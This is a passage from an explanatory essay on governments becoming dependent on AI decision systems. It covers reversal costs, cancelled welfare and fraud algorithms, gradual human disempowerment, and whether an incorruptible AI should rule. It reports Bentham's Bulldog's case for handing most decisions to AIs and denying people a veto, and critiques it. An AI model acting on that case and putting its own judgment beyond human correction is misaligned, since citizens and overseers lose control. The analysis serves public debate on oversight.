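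Public opposition could still slow the growth of dependency, since people clearly dislike it when someone describes it to them. But the accounting case suggests that even managers may not notice it developing. Voters would then learn of it only after a failure, when going back is already harder.

### When reversal stops paying

A government can keep a system it knows to be harmful because replacing it costs too much. Suppose, as an invented example, that a system does 4 million a year more harm than good and planners look five years ahead, so ending it is worth 20 million. Restoring human work costs 2 million in the first year but 40 million in the eighth, as staff leave and other offices adapt to the system. By then, ending the system costs more than the 20 million it is worth.

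| Year | Cost of restoring human work | Value of ending the system | Net result of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 million | 20 million | Gain of 18 million |
| 4 | 7 million | 20 million | Gain of 13 million |
| 6 | 17 million | 20 million | Gain of 3 million |
| 7 | 26 million | 20 million | Loss of 6 million |
| 8 | 40 million | 20 million | Loss of 20 million |

The system is no worse in year eight than in year one, but ending it is no longer worthwhile, partly because the planning horizon is short. Planners who looked eleven years ahead would value ending the system at 44 million and would still do it in year eight.

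Wrongly accused claimants bear most of the harm from a bad fraud system, while the agency pays for new staff, so the agency may undervalue reversal. If it counted only a quarter of the harm, it would value reversal at 5 million and would stop finding it worthwhile in year four. A court can order the agency to stop using the system regardless of the cost, but the agency would still lack the staff to do the work. *The Fall of an Algorithm* reports that when courts ruled against systems that assessed people's eligibility for care, officials "scrambled" to create a new process and train human assessors.

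### How governments stopped earlier systems

The systems in earlier sections ended, or survived, in very different ways.

| System | Outcome | Who acted | After how long | Human capacity that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Trust, three places in Hunan | Stopped | Local governments | Up to seven years | Discipline officials still investigated cases |
| Kentucky's bail recommendations | Weakened in practice | Judges, by following them less | Under five years | Judges still decided every case |
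| COMPAS in Wisconsin | Kept, with warnings | State supreme court | Three years after the Loomis case began | Judges still passed every sentence |
| MiDAS | Automatic fraud findings stopped | The agency | 22 months | About a third of the staff had gone |
| Robodebt | Stopped | The government, under pressure from court cases | More than four years | A team that had once reviewed about 20,000 files a year |
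| SyRI | Stopped | A court | About six years | Agencies still made their own investigations |
| Smart Check | Stopped during its pilot | A city alderman | A few months | Caseworkers resumed screening |
| Diella | Kept, with a smaller role than announced | The government | 14 months | Officials still award contracts |

Reversal was easiest where people had never stopped doing the work. Michigan, which had lost the most staff, still ended automatic findings in under two years. None of these governments was unable to stop, but most of the systems only gave officials information or recommendations, and none had replaced people for a whole generation of staff.

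*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) supports the same view with a larger collection of cases. It documents 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. The contributing factors, which could overlap, included the agency's own doubts about whether the system worked (31 cases), criticism or protest from civil society (26), critical media investigations (24) and legal action (19).

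The agency usually makes the final decision to cancel a system, but often only after outside pressure. Governments had already put 31 of the 61 systems into use before cancelling them. Critical press coverage was involved in 17 of those cancellations, and 18 resulted from a government review or legal challenge. *The Fall of an Algorithm* likewise found that owners chose to drop most of the abandoned systems, while those stopped by courts or regulators took much longer to end, often years. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose care an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours on the case and over $40,000 on experts. Courts are therefore slow, but they may be the only remedy when an agency refuses to listen.

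These cases are good evidence that delegation can be reversed, but weaker evidence that governments can usually stop using a system they depend on. Eighteen of the 61 were bans or moratoriums introduced, as far as Redden and colleagues could tell, before the system was in use, and another 12 ended during development or testing. A list of cancelled systems also leaves out those that an agency wanted to cancel but could not.

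Stopping a system also does not undo its decisions. In most cases in *The Fall of an Algorithm* where owners abandoned a system already in use, they did not reconsider its past results. The product may stay on the market too. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a tool for predicting crime, its maker renamed itself Geolitica and kept selling to other cities.

### What more capable AI changes

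Many of the cancelled systems were easy to criticise because they worked badly. Robodebt relied on a false assumption about income, and Smart Check was barely better than caseworkers at finding errors. An agency will have fewer reasons to cancel a system that is right far more often than officials, and may use it for longer and for harder tasks. The agency could then become more dependent on the system before its first serious failure.

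Capable AI could make it easier to do some of the work of taking authority back, such as writing manuals, converting old records or training new staff. An agency might also replace one supplier's model with another's more easily than it could once replace custom-built software. But changing models does not return authority to people. Officials who rely on a second AI to tell them how to work without the first still depend on AI.

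*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that before people compete with fully autonomous AI, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. In a public office, such teams could clear more files than officials working alone, even if the decisions gradually reflected the officials' own judgment less. Because the office would keep its staff, the loss of independent skill would be hard to see in employment figures. We can learn little about this case from the past cancellations, because most of those systems were separate programs that an agency could identify and turn off.

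### Gradual disempowerment

In the long run, this worry extends to whole states. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its institutions even if no AI tries to seize power. People influence a state by voting and protesting, but also because the state needs them to work, pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army. If AI can do these things better or more cheaply, the state has less reason to keep people healthy, educated or content.

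Taxes are the clearest example of a government's dependence on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits with "rentier states", which are funded by income such as oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. Governments today also depend on soldiers and police, so they cannot treat them too badly, and some officers may refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated forces would remove these limits. AI that drafts and interprets laws could also make the legal system too complicated for people to use without more AI.

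Honesty is part of what makes such a state attractive to its rulers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems under a government's firm control would not take bribes, build up power of their own or defy orders on grounds of conscience. A ruler who replaces officials with such systems therefore removes those who might refuse an unlawful order along with those who might take a bribe.

The early stages could look like good government. Kulveit and colleagues think crime and low-level corruption might fall and public services might improve, while elections continued but had less effect on what the state did. A voter or auditor who judged the change by bribery figures and waiting times would see only improvement. In the extreme version of their scenario, people would lose even basic freedoms.

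In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) place free societies in a narrow corridor between a state that is too strong and one that is too weak. Automating officials' discretion could make the state too strong, while powerful AI in private hands could make it too weak. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a chain in which institutions treat human deliberation as a harmful delay, delegate more, lose the capacity to do the work, and can then no longer contest the results. The chain closely resembles "failure by success", but the paper gives no evidence of how often institutions reach the last step.

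*Position* (2026) proposes a "token tax" on AI and urges governments to pass it before they lose the incentive to serve their citizens. It overstates its comparison with oil states by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman spend heavily on their citizens but allow them little political power. Norway is a counterexample because it became rich from oil and remained a democracy. It had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, which supports the paper's advice to act early.

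### Critics of the long-run argument

The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that states may neglect citizens whose labour they no longer need, but argues that the likely result is a small group with enormous power, not the disempowerment of everyone. The leaders of a few states and companies would foresee the danger, partly because truthful AI advisers would warn them, and there would be few enough of them to reach an agreement. The essay grants that everyone could lose control even if AI systems were aligned (reliably pursued what people want), but offers a guess that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

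The objection matters for forecasts of human extinction, but it does little to address worries about public authority. A minister's control of the software doesn't help a citizen who cannot challenge a tax decision. Good advisers also may not be enough. Responding to readers of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors gave the example of several small states in an arms race. Even if each had a loyal and brilliant AI diplomat, they might still fail to reach an agreement, because cleverer negotiators also find cleverer ways to threaten each other. The author was unsure whether such problems become easier or harder as everyone becomes more capable.

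*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests waiting, because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it, and by then they will have better AI to help. This is sensible if reversal stays about equally difficult. If it gets harder, as in the example above, a government that waits until year eight will understand the problem much better but be less able to fix it.

Jedlička criticizes these scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. Real societies resist, as when English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because their laws and institutions differ. The 61 cancelled systems fit this criticism well, since protest and the press helped to end many of them.

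But resistance can fail, and Jedlička describes the Luddites' direct impact as short-lived. He also imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", people whose income depends on AI and who would defend it politically. A small version of this bloc could form around a public agency's AI system if the agency's managers had built their careers on it and the supplier employed many local voters.

By October 2026 the idea had reached mainstream news, in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. It is still a forecast. No state today depends mainly on the output of AI, and the evidence from courts and welfare offices comes from a much earlier stage.

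### Safeguards for reversal

The cheapest safeguard is a contract that lets the agency leave its supplier. It should require the supplier to hand over all records in a usable format, explain the rules it built into the system, and keep the service running during the transition. Since September 2025, the European Union's Data Act has imposed part of this on cloud providers, which must let customers move their data and switch to a competitor. Such terms protect an agency from its supplier, but the agency still cannot decide claims itself if it has no caseworkers.

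If an AI system's authority has an expiry date, the system stops unless its supporters can justify renewing it, so opponents don't have to gather the evidence and political support to end it. A French law for the 2024 Olympics allowed AI to analyse video from security cameras only until 31 March 2025. Parliament voted to extend the trial, but the Constitutional Council struck down the extension because it did not belong in the bill that contained it. The expiry date forced a public decision, but the vote also showed how readily legislators will prolong a temporary power. If an agency has dismissed its staff by the expiry date, legislators may feel that they have no choice but to renew the system.

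Switching the system off as a rehearsal tests whether staff can work without it. Hospitals practise working on paper in case their electronic records fail, and since January 2025 EU law has required banks to test their plans for computer failures at least once a year. If the accounting company had switched its software off for a week each year, it would probably have discovered the lost skills before removing the software for good. An agency should use ordinary files for its rehearsal and measure errors as well as delays. A rehearsal of only a day or two proves little, because staff can postpone difficult cases until the system returns.

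The strongest protection is to have people keep deciding a share of ordinary cases without the system's advice. Aviation and the military have tried similar ways of preserving skills. In 2013 the US aviation regulator urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, and in 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in case satellite systems failed. Public agencies have much less experience with this. The published accounts of the systems compared above describe neither regular rehearsals nor a share of cases permanently set aside for people.

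Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year and sends a random 5 per cent to five experienced officers. Those officers could not take over all the work, but they could train others. Their 5,000 decisions would also preserve a human baseline for judging the system. If independent checkers reviewed those decisions and 5,000 of the system's, they would almost certainly detect a difference between error rates of 5 and 7 per cent.

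If the officers cost 250,000 a year, the agency will have spent 2 million on them by the end of year eight. If their presence keeps the cost of restoring human work at 10 million instead of 40 million, ending the harmful system would bring a net gain of 10 million, whereas without them the agency would have kept it. The officers are worth paying for if there is more than a 20 per cent chance that the agency will need to end the system at that point. The real threshold is probably lower, because the agency might discover the harm through the comparison years earlier, when reversal is cheaper.

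Keeping some cases with human officers brings back some of the risk of bribery that the system was meant to remove. Random allocation limits this risk, since a person who wants to bribe an officer has only a one in twenty chance of being assigned one. The agency would have to stop applicants from withdrawing and reapplying until they got a human officer, and prevent officers from controlling the allocation.

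## Whether an incorruptible AI should hold public authority

Keeping some cases with human officers allows a little bribery to return, which is worth accepting only if there is a reason to involve people. One reason is that whoever builds or instructs an AI may rig it, as the plans for Albania's Diella show. But if nobody could bribe or tamper with an AI, and it decided better than the officials it replaced, some writers think it should govern, while others think it would still have no right to.

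### Two arguments for a handover

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, builds the case from three premises:

1. Politics must first settle a society's fundamental values, which are the standard for judging policies.
2. Society should carry out the policies that do best by that standard.
3. AI is better than people at finding and carrying out such policies in certain areas of science, engineering and economics.

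People would therefore choose the goals, and AI would decide how to reach them. Sætra examines this idea by imagining a box of unknown origin that makes policy. Rigorous tests have found no major errors in its decisions, but nobody can work out how it reaches them. Sætra would use the box if God had made it, but sets conditions for using an AI, partly because profit-seeking companies make AIs. Under these conditions, people must be able to supervise the system, intervene when it fails and scale back its use. They must also keep democratic control of society's goals, perhaps by helping to design the algorithms.

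Goals and means are hard to separate. In the invented tender between North and South, the weight given to price looked like a technical setting, but it decided which company won. Sætra accepts that technical questions are political too, so the AI would make many political decisions even if people set the stated goals.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, proposes letting AI reconsider the goals as well. It argues that future AIs could be more virtuous and far more intelligent than people, and fast enough to handle decisions that people would make too slowly. It also argues that past societies committed terrible wrongs without recognising them, that ours probably does too, and that an AI that reasoned carefully about ethics and changed its mind would be more likely to notice such wrongs.

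Bentham's Bulldog would hand over most decisions to AIs only if people had strong evidence that they could trust them. The AIs would need to be good at philosophy, have stable preferences that changed only for good reasons, and have proved themselves in lower-stakes work such as running a company. The essay is mainly about the distant future, including the welfare of vast numbers of conscious digital minds. The argument based on those numbers doesn't support having an AI judge in a district court today, though the points about virtue, intelligence and speed might.

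Neither text discusses the harm of leaving corrupt officials in place while people debate the alternative. A bribe of 100 may be a day's income for a merchant and a month's for a street vendor. In a corrupt court, a person who cannot pay a bribe also loses to anyone who can. Each year of delay therefore harms poor people most, and they seldom have much say in how long it lasts.

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher reports the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's suggestion that privileged people may dislike automated decisions because they can count on human officials to be biased in their favour. Danaher does not endorse this, since software can reproduce human bias, but the suggestion is a good reason to ask who benefits when officials keep their discretion.

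### Someone to question, punish or vote out

Citizens can question a minister, prosecute a judge who takes bribes, and vote a government out, but they can do none of this to an AI. This objection is weaker if the AI really is incorruptible, because it needs no threat of punishment to stay honest. But elections also let voters remove an honest and competent government simply because they want something else.

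Sætra suggests making the AI's producers legally responsible, or creating a human council to oversee the AI and set its direction. Liability would improve on Arkansas, where the state, not the developer, paid for the harm. But a company that compensates people for errors still doesn't answer to voters for a policy. A council could, if citizens elected it. It would also become the obvious target for bribes, since control of the AI's goals would be worth more than any single official's favour. Corrupt council members could then misdirect even an incorruptible AI, but without a council the AI would answer to nobody.

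Bentham's Bulldog proposes that governments act only on plans that AIs from several leading companies all support. A reader on Forethought's website objected that conspirators would need to control only a few models. A company could also build a virtuous AI to encourage the handover, then use its access to change the AI afterwards. Bentham's Bulldog answered that an AI under a company's sway presumably wouldn't be virtuous, so it would not qualify. This answer excludes such an AI by definition, but it does not help a government find out whether an AI is virtuous or keep it virtuous after the handover.

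### Reasons that people can contest

Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. Danaher's main concern is opacity, meaning that people can't follow the reasoning even if nobody is hiding it. Danaher argues that legitimate public decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. This reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of those decisions, even when the results are good.

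Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software stores each item wherever there is space, so books may sit beside kitchen goods. Workers know that the purpose is efficiency, but they cannot find anything without the software. Danaher thinks citizens need to know more than a system's purpose. If a program looks for likely tax evaders, they must be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, though not every detail of the code.

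Sætra replies that politicians already rely on experts whose calculations they cannot follow, and judge the advice by its results. This works fairly well for tax policy, because a country can measure revenue and inequality, but badly for a single court judgment. A wrongly evicted tenant cannot find the court's mistake in statistics. The tenant needs to know that the court found no rent payment for March, and then needs someone to look at the receipt.

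Danaher considers human review only a partial answer, because most citizens and judges would need experts to explain the algorithm to them. Power would pass to those experts, a form of rule that political philosophers call epistocracy. But Danaher also rejects doing without algorithms, because they can help an understaffed tax agency or reduce bias. He ends by accepting that these gains may require some loss of participation, and says we should be sure we can live with that loss.

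### Good results and the right to rule

A surgeon may know much better than a patient whether an operation is wise, but still needs the patient's consent. Similarly, the philosopher David Estlund argues that public authority must rest on reasons that the people subject to it can understand and accept, not on good outcomes alone. If good outcomes were enough, whoever knew best how to achieve them would have the strongest claim to rule.

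Danaher holds that both results and procedure matter. Someone who cared only about results might approve of cruelty to a witness if it produced more accurate verdicts, and someone concerned only with procedure might defend a respectful process that regularly led to disaster.

Bentham's Bulldog finds it plausible that democratic participation matters only because it leads to better decisions. Existing limits on participation support this view less than they seem to. Children cannot vote, but they get the vote when they grow up. Adults already leave most decisions to representatives, whom they can replace. Nobody thinks voters who know nothing about cancer must help choose which treatments to develop, but cancer researchers do not use their expertise to evict people or send them to prison.

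For courts, the objection may also have some basis in law. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the right to a competent, independent and impartial tribunal allows no exceptions. Satterthwaite (2025), a UN expert, considers in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, a report to the United Nations General Assembly, that this right requires access to a human judge. This view does not bind states. The Polish journal article *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* ("The right to be judged by a human") argues that the covenant implies such a right and that the law should make it explicit.

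The objection does not give bribed officials a right to rule. A judge who sells verdicts violates the same absolute right to an impartial tribunal, and a hearing that only the rich can influence lets everyone else participate very little. The objection therefore supports honest human government, which people in a corrupt district do not have.

### Mistakes in values that become permanent

A government can correct a wrong tax rate more easily than a wrong idea of fairness, because the people or systems that hold the idea won't recognize it as a mistake. If an AI with a subtly wrong idea of fairness ran the courts, wrote the laws and advised voters, it might never face an effective challenge.

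Bentham's Bulldog replies that people have also locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. The essay calls for AIs that remain open to new moral arguments and, if the handover happens early, a legal process for people to take back control, similar to a constitutional convention. That process would be of little use if people could no longer do the work of governing.

The proposal's legal process is also in tension with its case against a veto. Bentham's Bulldog opposes giving people a veto, comparing it to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, and expects people to resist the AIs' most important moral advice. But people would be most likely to use the legal process when they disagreed strongly with the AIs, so it would work as a veto if it were easy to use. Making it very hard to use would leave little protection against a mistake.

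Checking the AI's values beforehand is also difficult, because philosophers disagree about which values are right. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AI is better at philosophy than the best people. They could judge the quality of its arguments, but a good argument can still lead to a false conclusion. This difficulty is a strong reason to avoid a general handover. It matters less for a court that applies published law to small claims, as long as a legislature can change the law and the court will follow the change.

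### Limits on what an AI may decide

Between these positions is the view that governments should delegate some decisions and refuse to delegate others. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* takes its tests from American administrative law. The paper is about using AI to regulate AI, but its tests also suit a benefits office or a court:

- Has the legislature given the AI a clear principle to follow, and not just a general grant of power?
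- Is the question so important that people should decide it themselves, or at least authorise the delegation explicitly?
- Does the AI consider all the evidence and give its true reasons, and not a plausible story composed afterwards?
- Can the people affected comment on the rules before they take effect, and must the AI address what they say?

The third test is especially useful because a court can apply part of it without understanding the software. Using that part alone, a judge could have rejected fraud findings that MiDAS based on unanswered questionnaires, or debts that Robodebt calculated without considering evidence people had already supplied. Establishing an AI's true reasons is harder, though the paper expresses hope that research into how models work could eventually reveal more about their reasoning than anyone can learn about an official's.

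In their essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that AI in a democracy should "decentralize rather than concentrate power" and strengthen individual people, not automate the decisions of a central authority. A legislator might use a trustworthy AI to turn principles into a bill without help from lobbyists. But if the party leadership used the same technology to write every member's bills, the members would lose power.

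The principle of spreading power is a good reason to be wary of a single national AI judge, but spreading power does not always reduce corruption. If power is spread among forty regional officers who all take bribes, a citizen may have to pay several of them. The principle works best when power goes to the people officials have exploited, for example when a free assistant helps tenants prepare their cases.

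### A district where every judge takes bribes

Suppose a district court hears 1,000 disputes a year. In 600 of them, one side bribes the judge and always wins, although it deserves to win only half the time, so 300 judgments are wrong. In the other 400, nobody pays a bribe and the judges make mistakes in 10 per cent, or 40 cases, which brings the total to 340 wrong judgments. An AI court would make mistakes in 10 per cent of all cases, or 100 a year, but would allow no appeal to a person.

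Whether the AI court's ban on appeals is harmful depends on who would hear them. If the same bribed judges did, the side with money would again win all 600 of its cases, and the total would return to 340. If honest judges from elsewhere heard them and corrected half of the AI's mistakes without adding any, the total would fall to 50.

None of the writers discusses this district, so the recommendations below are inferences from their arguments.

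| Position | What it recommends | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bentham's Bulldog | Open the AI court if it has done well in less important work | Evidence that it has hidden aims or that one group controls it |
| Sætra | Open it if people can supervise it and shut it down | A ban on human supervision as well as on appeals |
| Danaher | Be very reluctant, despite the better results | Reasons that litigants can understand and effectively challenge |
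| Satterthwaite | Refuse, and replace the bribed judges with honest ones | A right to have an honest human judge decide the case |
| Administrative law | Refuse while no outside court can check the process | An honest court that checks the AI's reasons and use of evidence |
| Schneier and Sanders | Refuse one central AI court, and give litigants their own tools | Control spread among independent bodies, with no dominant supplier |

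Four of the six positions rule out the AI court as described, but an honest outside judge with power over the result would satisfy Satterthwaite and largely satisfy Danaher and the administrative-law tests. A state that can run an AI court can probably also pay a few judges from another region to hear appeals by video. It would have to guard against litigants trying to buy a favourable assignment. Satterthwaite describes doubts about Poland's software for assigning cases, which in a single draw gave one judge 56 cases and others few or none. The authorities had not published its source code.

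If no honest judge is available anywhere, the AI court makes fewer mistakes in total, but those mistakes may fall mostly on one group. Suppose 100 of the cases involve tenants with spoken leases whose landlords always pay the judge. The bribed judges wrong 50 of these tenants. If the AI handles spoken agreements badly, 80 of its 100 mistakes might be in these tenants' cases. They would then be worse off than under the bribed judges, with nobody to hear their complaint, even though the district as a whole would be much better off.

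For disputes about money, a temporary AI court could still be justified if independent auditors looked for such patterns and the state used the time to appoint honest judges. The state could later compensate a tenant who had wrongly lost a deposit. A temporary AI court is harder to justify in criminal cases. It might imprison fewer innocent people than the bribed judges, but the state could not give back the years any of them lost. The covenant also gives everyone convicted of a crime the right to have a higher tribunal review the conviction and sentence. If the same AI did that review, it would probably repeat its mistakes.
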